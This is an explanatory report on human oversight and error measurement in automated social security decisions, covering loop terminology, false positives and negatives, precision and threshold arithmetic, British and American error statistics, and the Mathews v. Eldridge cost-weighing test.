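# Human oversight and the handling of errors in automated social security decisions

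## What social security agencies automate and where people take part

Social security agencies pay pensions, unemployment benefit, child allowances and help with rent. They make an enormous number of small decisions about whether a person qualifies, how much to pay and whether last year's decision still holds. Software does part of this work. In some agencies it only sorts incoming documents; in others it calculates entitlements or selects claims for an investigator to examine. Its mistakes can leave people with less money than they are entitled to or give money to people who are not entitled to it. The usual safeguard is a person who can correct these mistakes. How effective this is depends a good deal on where in the process the person is involved and what they have the power to change.

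### The tasks and the machines

Agencies automate four main tasks: checking a claimant's circumstances against the conditions in the law, calculating the benefit amount, extracting information from documents, and selecting cases for closer examination. Three kinds of software do most of this work, and the differences between them matter when errors occur.

A rules-based system applies fixed legal or administrative conditions and makes no predictions, so the same inputs always give the same result. *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025, describes an example in Catalonia, where the law obliges energy companies to keep a minimum supply running for poor households that cannot pay their bills. Each month, the companies send municipalities a list of customers in arrears. Civil servants upload the list to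 a shared platform, which fetches data on each household, checks it against the criteria and produces a pre-filled eligibility report. Municipalities cannot automate the whole procedure because the household, and sometimes each adult in it, must consent before anyone looks up the data.

A predictive score estimates from past cases how likely a claim is to be incorrect. Canada has used a similar tool. Emergency benefits during the pandemic left the country with a backlog of older unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) describes a model that predicted the most likely outcome of each recalculation and whether it would affect the claimant. The agency used these predictions to sort the work, so officers had fewer files to open. The OECD does not describe the model changing any payments, but the predictions did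 influence whose files got an officer's attention, as a fraud score does.

The third kind of software reads documents. Kela, Finland's social security institution, uses a chain of programs to process the attachments that people send with their applications, such as rental contracts and bank statements. The programs convert the format, recognise the text and classify the document. Kela's staff still make the benefit decisions, but a misfiled rental contract can make a complete application look incomplete. These programs are much narrower than the large language models behind ChatGPT, which generate text as well as process it. Agencies use those newer models mostly for peripheral tasks, in chatbots and office work. The OECD reports that the main French and Italian institutions are testing AI for internal knowledge management and communication with beneficiaries, and are proceeding cautiously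 because EU law classes many uses in this field as high-risk.

Whether the Catalan system counts as AI is disputed. The OECD includes it because it turns inputs into reports that influence decisions. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026), of the International Labour Office (the secretariat of the UN's labour agency, the ILO), distinguishes fixed formulas, statistical scores whose formula a person can inspect, and machine-learning models whose logic exists only as learned weights. He separates them because each fails differently, so claimants have to contest each differently. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (an American civil-rights non-profit) and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, groups all these types together. It points out that coded rules have repeatedly failed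 in American benefit programmes, and that such failures affect more people and are harder to trace than a clerk's mistake. Both approaches seem right for their own purposes. Someone challenging a decision needs to know which type of system produced it, but someone deciding whether a system needs oversight should not exempt it because it is "only rules".

The OECD found that current uses are mostly in client support, back-office processing and fraud detection, and that prediction for other purposes is still unusual. By May 2025, a European observatory had counted 58 AI uses related to social protection by national governments in the EU. The OECD also cites a 2021 survey, which it attributes to the International Social Security Association (ISSA), in which 26% of 166 government agencies already had chatbots and another 59% planned to have them within three years. That survey is weak evidence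 about benefit claims today because it predates the current generation of language models and its respondents may not have been social security bodies in particular. ISSA is now gathering examples directly through *TechByte*, a catalogue of real applications in social security.

### Why agencies automate

The OECD reports that Kela's platform processed more than 16 million attachments in 2024 and saved an estimated 38 person-years of staff time. If a person-year is about 1,600 hours, the platform saved only roughly 14 seconds per attachment, so the total was large because there were so many attachments.

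Staffing is another reason to automate. Germany's Federal Employment Agency receives over 100,000 job advertisements a year in various formats, and staff used to spend more than ten minutes classifying each one. A tool called ADEST now proposes the entries. By the agency's internal estimate, it has cut that time by over 60%, or about 10,000 hours a year. The German government backs such tools partly because it expects a shortage of workers in labour and social security services.

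Speed matters most in emergencies. An official of Services Australia, which pays that country's benefits, told an international forum in 2025 that automation had put disaster payments into people's accounts within two hours, Malaysiakini reported. Agencies also want consistency. Catalan municipalities applied the energy law differently from one another, as German regional offices did when classifying adverts, until each group had a common system with a single baseline.

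Agencies also use AI to reduce improper payments. Brazil's social security institute uses it to find beneficiaries who have died, so that payments stop sooner, and the United Kingdom uses it to help detect fraud in benefit claims. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban are sceptical of the emphasis on fraud. They write that in American programmes, fraud by recipients is rare and accounts for only a small amount of improper spending. They also list cutting programme costs, whether by lowering benefits or by rationing scarce resources, among the goals that agencies state.

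Automation can save money and also help more people get the support they are eligible for. Before Catalonia automated its reports, more than half of eligible households were missing out on protected supply, by one estimate, largely because the procedure was so cumbersome. All these success stories call for some caution, though. The OECD chose its three cases partly because they had built-in safeguards, and it reports savings in hours, which do not measure how many decisions were wrong.

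### One claim from application to appeal

Hanne, an invented claimant, works in a warehouse, and her employer has cut her hours. In March she applies for a housing allowance at an invented agency, where her claim is one of 100,000.

Several people have made decisions that affect a claim before the claimant fills in the form. A minister or senior manager chose to use software for the benefit. Policy staff and programmers wrote the rules and settled questions that the statute leaves open, such as which month a late wage payment belongs to. Caseworkers labelled the training data, probably without thinking of it that way, because each old file they closed as "correct" or "incorrect" became an example used to train a model. Someone also set the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim as possibly wrong.

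Hanne uploads her lease and three payslips. The software reads the text, but one payslip is blurred, so a clerk types in the figure. The rules-based part finds her eligible for 310 euros a month. The predictive part gives her a high score because irregular hours often went with errors in past claims, and the system flags her claim for a check. The flag doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A caseworker opens the file, phones the employer, is satisfied and decides the case in her favour. If her score had been just below the threshold, the agency might have paid her without anyone opening the file.

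In October, a comparison with tax records finds more income than Hanne declared. Someone then has to decide whether to suspend her payment while the agency checks, unless the agency has automated that decision too. Suspension seems temporary to office staff, but Hanne's rent is due on the first of the month. The caseworker concludes that she earned too much and ends the allowance.

A claimant appeals after an automated system cuts her benefit because of extra income. The person hearing the appeal reads a letter from her employer, sees that the extra income was back pay for January and February, and restores the money. If a dozen other appeals also involve back pay, the rule is probably at fault rather than any one file. Someone with enough authority can then stop the system, or at least that part of it, until programmers fix it.

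### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in an automated decision. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system decides, and a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the decision takes effect with no person involved, and the claimant may not deal with a person until they appeal.

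People use "human in the loop" loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any process that builds in human oversight, intervention and collaboration "at strategic points", which would include much supervision from a distance. In Malaysiakini's report, Services Australia's phrase "always human in the loop" refers to cases in which AI detects signs of self-harm or family violence and passes them to an officer. The same report presents the two-hour payments as automated. An agency can therefore have people in the loop for only some of its claims. Japan uses AI to identify the claims that need human review, and the share that goes to review has fallen over two years, according to the OECD. Any assessment of this arrangement has to start with how the software picks those claims.

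The labels also leave out what the person can do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to pin this down with the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that, at certain points, passes a question to an outside source and carries on with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results (stopping the machine altogether does not count as a result). Three arrangements follow:

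- In trivial monitoring the program asks no real question. The person can let it run or halt it, and that is all.
- In endpoint action it asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the person's answer is the outcome.
- In involved interaction it asks several, and each answer shapes what the program does next.

Suppose the caseworker's screen in October had read "end allowance", with one button to confirm and another to halt. That would be trivial monitoring, even though the allowance could not end without his click and the agency could truthfully say it had a human in the loop. If he could also keep the allowance or change the amount, it would be endpoint action. If he could tell the program that the income belonged to January, get a new calculation and then question that result too, it would be involved interaction, and he would be much more likely to find the back pay. ADEST is at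 least at the second level, since staff see the original advert beside each proposed entry, with a confidence score, and can accept, modify or reject the entry.

Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, but that responsibility for the result becomes harder to establish the more often work passes between the person and the program.

### Control of one decision and control of the system

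The loop vocabulary describes human involvement in a single decision. Hanne's caseworker could have saved her allowance in October by noticing the back pay, but the same rule would still have applied to the next claimant with back pay. The points at which people acted on her claim differ most in how many claims each action affects.

| Point | Who usually acts | What the act reaches |
|---|---|---|
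| Choosing the use | Ministers, senior managers | Every claim |
| Writing the rule | Legislators, policy staff, programmers | Every claim under that rule |
| Labelling training data | Caseworkers, through their past findings | Every later score |
| Setting the threshold | Managers | Which claims get a flag, and how many |
| Deciding the case | A caseworker | One claim |
| Suspending payment | A caseworker, or software on standing instructions | One claim, or a whole batch |
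| Hearing the appeal | An appeal officer or tribunal | One claim, unless the ruling sets a precedent |
| Stopping the system | Senior managers, ministers, courts | Every claim from then on |

Some actions have wider effects than the person intends. When German staff correct the ADEST entry for one advert, the correction also helps to improve the model.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make much the same distinction between two kinds of definition of oversight. The first concerns a single decision, in which a person keeps or changes a finished output, uses the output as one aid to their own judgement, or supplies information and leaves the final determination to the machine. The second covers the whole life of a system, from the choice to use it to its retirement, and involves outside groups, teams and audits. They hold that the second approach suits public benefits better, but they also want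 people to take part in individual decisions. They argue that whoever oversees a system should have actual power to monitor, modify, suspend or retire it. They are advocates with experience of fighting such systems, and they concede that research has not yet established which forms of oversight work in benefits administration.

The ISSA material focuses more on the decision itself. The association's knowledge site carries an ILO working paper, *Effects of digitalization on the human centricity of social security administration and services* (2023), which is not an ISSA rule. The paper says that people should keep control of decision-making and that machines should augment human decisions without replacing them. It covers social policy through to service delivery, but this standard applies to the moment of decision. An agency could meet it in every one of its 100,000 cases while nobody had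 the authority to change the back-pay rule. Chiodo and colleagues call that authority "human in command", meaning that people determine how the system works at a high level.

A manager who oversees decisions at that level watches monthly totals and will never see a blurred payslip. An agency needs somebody who can change Hanne's result and somebody, rarely the same person, who can change the rule.

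## What counts as a false positive or a false negative

The person who can change Hanne's result and the person who can change the rule both need to know what kind of mistake they are looking at. The standard terms, "false positive" and "false negative", come from testing, where a positive result means that the test found what it was looking for and a false result is a mistaken one. These terms are confusing in social security because agencies test for two different things. An eligibility check looks for people who qualify, whereas a fraud screen looks for claims that are wrong.

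### One harm with two names

When an agency cuts off someone who is entitled to her money, the error can correctly be called either a false negative or a false positive. An official who treats the process as an eligibility test will call it a false negative, because she was eligible and the test found that she wasn't. An official in the fraud unit will call it a false positive, because the software marked a correct claim as suspect. Both could agree that the agency must reduce false positives and still want opposite things, since the first would mean fewer payments to ineligible people and the second would mean fewer eligible people cut off.

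| What happens | If "positive" means eligible | If "positive" means suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusion: the agency refuses, cuts off, suspends or underpays an entitled person | False negative | Starts as a false positive |
| Wrongful payment: the agency pays someone who is not entitled, or pays too much | False positive | Starts as a false negative |

From here on, this report uses the definitions in the right-hand column. A false positive is a correct claim that the system flags, and a false negative is an incorrect claim that it does not flag. The terms "wrongful exclusion" and "wrongful payment" refer to the resulting effects on people and money.

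The table uses "starts as" because a flag alone does not stop payments. Hanne's flag in March was a false positive that did not lead to exclusion. The match with tax records in October was also a false positive, and she lost the allowance because of it.

A correct flag can still lead to a wrongful exclusion, for example when a claimant receives 20 euros a month too much and the caseworker ends her whole allowance. A badly written rule can also underpay thousands of people without flagging anyone. An agency that wants to know how much harm it does therefore has to count wrongful exclusions and underpayments directly, because a count of false positives would include neither of these cases.

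### The arithmetic of a flag

Four fractions describe how a screen performs:

- Base rate = incorrect claims ÷ all claims
- False positive rate = correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims
- False negative rate = incorrect claims not flagged ÷ all incorrect claims
- Precision = incorrect claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims

Suppose that 3% of the 100,000 claims at Hanne's agency are incorrect. The software flags 80% of the incorrect claims, so its false negative rate is 20%. It also flags 5% of the correct ones. It therefore catches 2,400 of the 3,000 incorrect claims and misses 600, and it wrongly flags 4,850 of the 97,000 correct claims. The agency gets 7,250 flags in total, and 2,400 of them are right, which gives a precision of about 33%.

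A caseworker who opens a flagged file will therefore find nothing wrong about two times in three, even though the software wrongly flags only one correct claim in twenty. People use "false positive rate" loosely for both proportions, so the agency can report 5% and its critics 67% for the same software in the same month, and both can be calculating correctly. Someone with a correct claim needs the 5% figure to know how likely they are to be flagged, while a caseworker needs the 67% figure to decide how much weight a flag deserves.

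Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The software classifies 94,550 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or about 95%, but a program that flagged no claims would score 97%.

Now keep the software as it is and suppose that 20% of the claims are incorrect.

| | 3% incorrect | 20% incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Right flags | 2,400 | 16,000 |
| Missed cases (false negatives) | 600 | 4,000 |
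| Wrong flags (false positives) | 4,850 | 4,000 |
| All flags | 7,250 | 20,000 |
| Precision | 33% | 80% |

Precision has gone from one flag in three to four in five, and nobody has improved the software. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of incorrect claims that the software catches and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The software flags 80% of incorrect claims and 5% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is incorrect by 16, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 3%, the odds rise from 3 to 97 to 48 to 97, a probability of about one in three. At 20%, they rise from 1 to 4 to 16 to 4, a probability of 80%. More than half of flagged claims are incorrect only when the base rate is above 1 in 17, a little under 6%. To reach a precision of 80% at a 3% base rate while still catching 80% of incorrect claims, the agency would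 have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%.

Real base rates vary this widely within one country. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, involved an overpayment. For Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, it was 3 in 100. A precision figure from one benefit is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. The calculation above holds the error rates fixed, but an agency would have to check this too. They may differ between benefits, because the signs of an undeclared job do not help in judging whether someone's arthritis has improved.

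### Cases that fit badly

The formulas work only if every claim is either correct or incorrect and somebody can find out which. To settle this in practice, the British department has a specialist team check a sample of claims each year, and its statisticians need a ruling on every claim that is hard to classify.

A delay can do harm even when the final decision is right. Suppose that in October the agency had suspended Hanne's allowance, taken nine weeks to check the back pay and then paid her everything it owed. The final decision would match the facts, but she would have gone through two rent days without the money. It makes more sense to count this as a wrongful exclusion that lasted nine weeks. Delay can also cause wrongful payment, for example when an office learns of a pay rise and takes months to act on it. The Department for Work and Pensions' category of official error covers payments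 that are wrong because the authorities failed to act, delayed or made a mistaken assessment.

Even a slightly wrong payment is incorrect in law. In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, treats any payment at a rate other than the one in legislation as irregular, whether it is too high or too low. A pension that is 5p a week out is therefore an incorrect claim. However, the department leaves errors of 10p a week or less out of its headline count of incorrect claims and reports them separately. Many of the errors above that threshold are still small. In Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, 33 in 100 claims had an overpayment, but more than half of those overpayments were under £10 a week. A count of claims gives a £9 error the same weight as a £900 one, so the amount of money should be reported alongside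 it.

Underpayments complicate the definitions further. A claim that pays too little is incorrect, so flagging it is correct, and failing to flag it is a false negative that harms the claimant instead of the budget. A screen designed to detect only overpayments will miss such claims. This problem does not arise in the invented caseload because all its incorrect claims are assumed to pay too much, but real caseloads also include underpayments.

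Procedural denials are harder, because often nobody knows the answer. Some claimants whom the department draws for its sample never take part in the review, and it suspends their benefit and later ends it. For most of them it has very little evidence about their circumstances or why they did not respond, so its statisticians apply assumptions:

- If someone had already raised a suspicion of fraud while gathering data for the review, the claim counts as fraud.
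- If there was no such suspicion and the person claimed again within four months, at a similar rate, it counts as not fraud.
- If neither applies, the claim is "inconclusive" and drops out of the headline figures.

Scaled up to all spending, these unexplained cases came to about £1,420 million in the year to March 2026, and nearly four-fifths of them were inconclusive. The second group, about £190 million, covers people who came back and qualified for much the same amount. It deserves more attention than it gets, because these people were probably entitled all along.

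The British method at least keeps the unknown cases separate. An agency that records every procedural termination as a confirmed error will overstate its software's precision. Suppose 500 of the 4,850 people who were wrongly flagged miss a letter and lose their benefit as a result. If the agency records those 500 claims as incorrect, it will count 2,900 correct flags out of 7,250, and precision will appear to rise from 33% to 40%, even though all 500 people were entitled to the benefit they lost. Agencies should therefore record procedural terminations separately until somebody establishes whether the person qualified.

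By the definition above, a flag on an honest mistake is correct because the amount is wrong. Calling the mistake fraud is a separate judgement, which can be wrong even when the flag is right. The British fraud category is broader than many readers will assume. It requires that the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on their entitlement, but intent need only be suspected. The published fraud rate is therefore not a rate of proven fraud or of convictions.

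The difference matters when a vendor offers to predict fraud specifically. The department classifies about two-thirds of the money it overpays as fraud. If the same share held for the 2,400 correct flags at Hanne's agency, 1,600 would concern fraud, and the software's precision as a fraud detector would be 22%.

Some claimants are overpaid because of a change they could not have been expected to notice, such as a disability easing slowly until they no longer meet the conditions for their award. The department labels these cases "Not Reasonably Expected To Know" and leaves them out of its headline overpayments figure. In Personal Independence Payment, they came to 3.6% of spending (about £1,030 million), more than the headline overpayments of 2.3% (£660 million).

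Finally, the true status of some claims is in dispute. Until policy staff decide whether late wages count in the month Hanne earned them or the month they arrived, two competent officers can read the same file and disagree about whether her claim is correct, and more information about her would not settle the disagreement. Anyone who publishes an error rate for cases like this has to choose whose judgement to treat as correct, and the rate depends on that choice. Disability claims are the clearest example, since so much depends on whether a person could work.

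### How often people get disability claims wrong

Software can only be judged by comparison, usually with human officials. Two American studies give an idea of how well officials do at one of the hardest tasks in the field, deciding disability claims. Both cover the disability programmes of the US Social Security Administration, where an application can pass through several stages of decision and appeal.

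In *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?*, Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust (2004) used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, to study people who had applied for disability benefits between 1992 and 1996. They compared the agency's final decision, after any appeals, with whether the applicants described themselves as disabled. They treated both as noisy signals of true disability, which nobody observes directly, and assumed that neither was systematically biased. On that basis, they estimated that about 20% of the applicants who finally received benefits were not disabled, and that about 60% of those finally rejected were disabled.

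These two percentages, like precision, measure how often each kind of decision was wrong. They do not measure how likely the agency was to refuse a disabled applicant, which also depends on the share of applicants who received benefits. If 70 out of 100 applicants received benefits, the 20% and 60% figures imply that 74 applicants were disabled and that the agency refused 18 of them, or 24%. If only 50 received benefits, 70 applicants would be disabled and the agency would have refused 30 of them, or 43%.

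Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, matched survey answers to the agency's administrative records, identified people whose disability prevented them from working, and counted how many the agency had rejected. They call false rejections "widespread". Work-disabled women were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than work-disabled men, after controlling for health conditions, occupation and demographics. The gap arose because the agency assessed women as having more remaining capacity to work. An overall error rate would have hidden this gap, which is a reason to break down any human baseline by group before using it as a standard for software.

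The main doubt about both studies is that they rely, wholly or partly, on what people say about themselves to determine who is truly disabled. People who have applied for disability benefit have a motive to describe themselves as disabled, and so do people who have stopped working and want a respectable reason. The survey question is also looser than the legal test, and a person's health may change between the decision and the interview.

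*How Large Is the Bias in Self-Reported Disability?* (2004), a companion paper by Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky, Chan and colleagues, addressed the objection by testing whether applicants' own reports matched the agency's award decisions on average. It could not reject the hypothesis that they did, which is evidence against widespread exaggeration. The result doesn't show who was right in any particular case, because the two can agree on average and still differ for many individuals.

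Exaggeration would push up the 60% figure, as rejected applicants insisted that they were disabled, but it cannot easily explain the 20%. People on disability benefit have nothing obvious to gain by telling an interviewer that they are not disabled, though some may have recovered since the award. Exaggeration would not produce the gender gap either, unless women exaggerated more than men with the same conditions.

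It seems safe to conclude that experienced officials often made both kinds of error, including wrongful refusals, even with appeals available. The exact percentages are much less certain, and the older ones describe decisions from the 1990s. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust also built a statistical screening rule that made considerably fewer errors than the agency. That is encouraging for automation, but a major reservation is that the rule used survey answers people gave when no money depended on them. Applicants might answer differently when their benefits are at stake.

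### What the British re-checks find

The British figures use another proxy for the truth, a second review by specialist staff. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that in the year to March 2026 it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, and underpaid 0.4%, or £1.2 billion. Neither rate had changed significantly from the year before. The overpayments came from fraud, including suspected fraud (2.2% of spending), claimants' mistakes (0.6%) and official error (0.4%).

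The 3.2% looks like the 3% base rate of the invented caseload, but it is a share of money, whereas a base rate is a share of claims. The difference is large:

| Benefit | Spending overpaid | Spending underpaid | Claims overpaid, per 100 | Claims underpaid, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 8.5% | 0.4% | 21 | 2 |
| Pension Credit | 10.0% | 1.3% | 33 | 4 |
| Housing Benefit | 6.2% | 0.3% | 15 | 3 |
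| Personal Independence Payment | 2.3% | 0.2% | 3 | under 1 |
| State Pension | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2 | 5 |
| Disability Living Allowance | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2 | 7 |

The State Pension takes up nearly half of all spending and has few overpayments, so it lowers the overall overpayment rate. In the last two rows, unusually, more claims have an underpayment than an overpayment. One large cause of State Pension underpayments is gaps in old records that should have protected the pensions of people who stayed at home to care for someone. These gaps arose mostly because officials recorded those people's entitlement incorrectly.

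These errors affect the department as well as claimants. In July 2026 the head of the National Audit Office again qualified his opinion on the department's accounts because of fraud and error, meaning that he could not approve part of them (*DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). By 2025 his office had qualified the accounts for 37 years in a row.

The British totals of £9.9 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments cover different things, so they do not show that the system errs about eight times as much in claimants' favour. The overpayments include fraud and claimants' mistakes as well as official error, while the underpayments have included only official error since the 2023-24 figures. The department now publishes the money that people miss through their own mistakes in a separate series on unfulfilled eligibility. People whom the department wrongly refuses altogether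 receive no payment, so they are not counted among the underpayments.

Official error allows a fairer comparison because the department counts both overpayments and underpayments. Mistakes by the department and other authorities led to about £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments, and the margins of uncertainty overlap. British officials' mistakes therefore cost claimants about as much as they cost the Treasury.

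*DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (Dunton, 2026) reports a complaint from the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. The committee said that the department was making progress but that its plans focused too little on mistakes by civil servants. The department has a reasonable answer if only overpayments count, because official error makes up just a ninth of them. Its answer is much weaker if underpayments count too, because all underpayments in the main statistics result from official error.

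## How the two errors are weighed and who decides

Whether British officials should worry more about their own mistakes depends on how bad it is to underpay someone by a pound compared with overpaying them by a pound. An agency that screens claims faces a similar question about how bad it is to flag a correct claim compared with missing an incorrect one. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging claims answers that question, knowingly or not.

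### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is incorrect, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the agency flags the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

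Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the agency should flag when

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

A hypothetical British agency has the same caseload as Hanne's, 100,000 claims of which 3,000 are incorrect. Its managers put the cost of a false positive at £500, for staff time and the trouble a check causes the claimant. They put the cost of a false negative at £1,500, which is the £1,600 the agency would lose minus the £100 it would spend on a check. The threshold is 500 ÷ (500 + 1,500), or 0.25. An officer should therefore check any claim with more than a 25% chance of being incorrect, even if it is probably correct.

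Now suppose that a flag suspends payment until an officer has looked at the file, much as the British tax authority suspended payments on thousands of Child Benefit claims in 2025. A false positive can now mean missed rent and expensive borrowing, so the managers put its cost at £3,000. Because the right threshold depends on what a flag triggers, it rises to 3,000 ÷ 4,500, or 0.67, even though the software and the claims are the same.

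The 7,250 flags in the earlier calculation might break down by score like this:

| Probability that the claim is incorrect | Flagged claims | Of which incorrect | Net gain if a flag starts a check | Net gain if a flag suspends payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 | £900,000 | £150,000 |
| 0.40 | 2,250 | 900 | £675,000 | −£2,700,000 |
| 0.20 | 4,000 | 800 | −£400,000 | −£8,400,000 |
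| All flags | 7,250 | 2,400 | £1,175,000 | −£10,950,000 |

If a flag only starts a check, the agency gains about £1.2 million, but it would gain another £400,000 by not flagging the claims at 0.20. The 25% threshold applies to each claim, and these fall below it, which is easy to miss because precision averages 33% across all the flags. If a flag suspends payment, the same 7,250 flags do about £11 million more harm than good, and only the top 1,000 are worth making.

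The rule works only if the scores are probabilities, meaning that about 25 of every 100 claims scored 0.25 turn out to be incorrect. Some tools only rank claims by how suspicious they look, and an agency has to compare their scores with reviewed cases before it can use the rule.

The cost of a false positive must also include accidental harm. Suppose again that 500 of the 4,850 wrongly flagged people miss a letter and lose their benefit, and that each loss does £3,000 of harm. That comes to £1.5 million, or about £310 per false positive. The threshold should then be 0.35 instead of 0.25, even though the flag's only official effect is to prompt a check.

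### When staff numbers set the threshold

An agency may never make this calculation. It may instead have the software rank the claims and flag only as many from the top as its officers can check.

With time for 1,000 checks, the British agency would stop at the claims scored 0.70. It would leave 2,250 claims at 0.40 unchecked, although checking each of them is worth £300 on average after all costs, which is a good argument for hiring more officers. With time for 7,250 checks, it would also check the claims at 0.20 and lose £100 on each. In both cases the threshold depends on staffing. It falls when the agency recruits and rises when many officers are off sick, even though nobody has reconsidered how serious either error is.

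An agency can combine the two methods. The cost rule sets a minimum score, below which the agency flags nothing even if officers are idle. Officers work down from the highest score towards that minimum as far as staffing allows. When time is short, ranking claims by the expected gain from a check instead of by probability alone also helps, because errors differ so much in size.

### Is wrongful exclusion worse?

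The costs above are invented, and the most disputed part of any real estimate is how to compare money that an entitled person doesn't get with money that goes to someone who isn't entitled. Many people think that wrongful exclusion is worse than wrongful payment of the same sum. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who claim means-tested benefits have little other money, so losing £1,000 hurts one of them more than it hurts the public purse, which spreads the loss over millions of taxpayers.
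2. Back pay returns the £1,000 but may come too late to save a tenancy, whereas the agency can often recover an overpayment in instalments.
3. The agency has staff, data and legal powers to correct a wrongful payment. An excluded person has to notice the mistake, work out the reason, find evidence and appeal, and has less money to live on in the meantime.
4. An agency should therefore give wrongful exclusion more weight than a wrongful payment of the same size.

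The argument from need is strong for a housing allowance but weak for a state pension that goes to rich and poor alike. It gains some support because overpaid money usually goes to someone who is also fairly poor, so society as a whole loses less than the amount recorded in the accounts. The argument from correction seems the hardest to answer, since it took a letter from Hanne's employer and an appeal to undo a mistake the agency had made with its own data.

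The premises support giving a wrongful suspension (a false positive) more weight than an undetected overpayment (a false negative) of the same amount, but they do not support any particular ratio. In practice the amounts differ. An undetected overpayment can run for years, while a wrongful suspension can end in a fortnight. A false negative can therefore cost £1,500 and a false positive only £500 without contradicting the argument.

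One of four common objections is that budgets are limited, so the real loser from a wrongful payment is another claimant, not a comfortable taxpayer. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach*, writes that low-income households suffer most from improper payments in American food assistance, and that people overlook this. The strength of the objection depends on how the state funds the benefit. If a fund has a fixed cap and a waiting list, each wrongful payment keeps someone waiting. If everyone who qualifies gets paid, wrongful payments affect other claimants indirectly, through later budget decisions.

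A second objection is that wrongful payments damage public trust. CBS News, in *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*, quotes Republican congressman Tim Burchett telling a hearing that every dollar of food assistance should feed eligible people in need and that not every dollar does. Voters who agree with him may support cuts that also hurt people entitled to help. That worry is fair, but wrongful exclusion damages trust too, mostly among people politicians hear from less often.

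Organised fraud is a better objection, because the argument from need does not apply when the money goes to criminals. Such fraud can also grow if an agency ignores it, so one missed case may cost much more than the amount claimed. However, a lower threshold for checking claims would not catch all of it. CBS News describes thieves who copy the details of benefit cards, and recipients who sell their benefits for cash. Both can happen after an official has correctly decided the claim.

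The last objection is that overpaid people often have to give the money back. CBS News reports that federal law requires American food assistance recipients to repay overpayments, and that states typically deduct the money from later monthly payments. A family that spent the extra money in good faith then has too little to live on a year later, so tolerating overpayments is less kind than it looks. If the law allowed it, an agency could weaken this objection by writing off debts that its own mistakes caused. But it would then lose the money permanently, which would also weaken the argument from irreversibility.

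On balance, wrongly withholding a means-tested benefit is worse than wrongly paying out the same sum, especially when the exclusion takes effect immediately. This is much less clear for small underpayments, for benefits that go to people with other income, and wherever organised fraud is common.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and *Bureaucratic Justice*

The US Supreme Court had to weigh many of the same considerations in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials decided in 1972 that he was no longer disabled. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The justices said that courts should weigh three factors in such cases:

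- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

The test is close to the reasoning behind the threshold rule. An extra safeguard is worth having if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the harm of a mistake, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. The Court applied the test to cases in general and ruled against Eldridge. He could have a hearing after his benefit stopped, with back pay if he won, and the benefit did not depend on financial need. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on.

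The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge acknowledged that a claimant like Eldridge could wait more than a year for a final decision. It also reasoned that, because budgets are limited, the cost of protecting people who are probably not entitled may fall on those who are. The majority treated the loss of payments as reversible on average, but Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped.

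Jerry Mashaw, an American legal scholar, criticised the Court's test in 1976 for leaving out values such as dignity. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) examines the same disability programme and describes three ideals of fair administration. Under bureaucratic rationality, officials try to make accurate decisions while keeping the combined cost of errors and administration as low as possible. Under professional treatment, they try to help the person in front of them, as a doctor would. Under moral judgment, they hear both sides and decide who deserves what.

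The threshold rule belongs to bureaucratic rationality, an ideal that Mashaw largely defended for a programme of that size. But a good ratio will not satisfy someone who thinks in terms of moral judgment. If the British agency suspends 1,000 people with a score of 0.70, 300 of those suspensions will be wrong. Under the threshold rule, suspending all 1,000 is still worth doing, but each of the 300 people wrongly suspended has a legitimate complaint.

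### Who sets the ratio in practice

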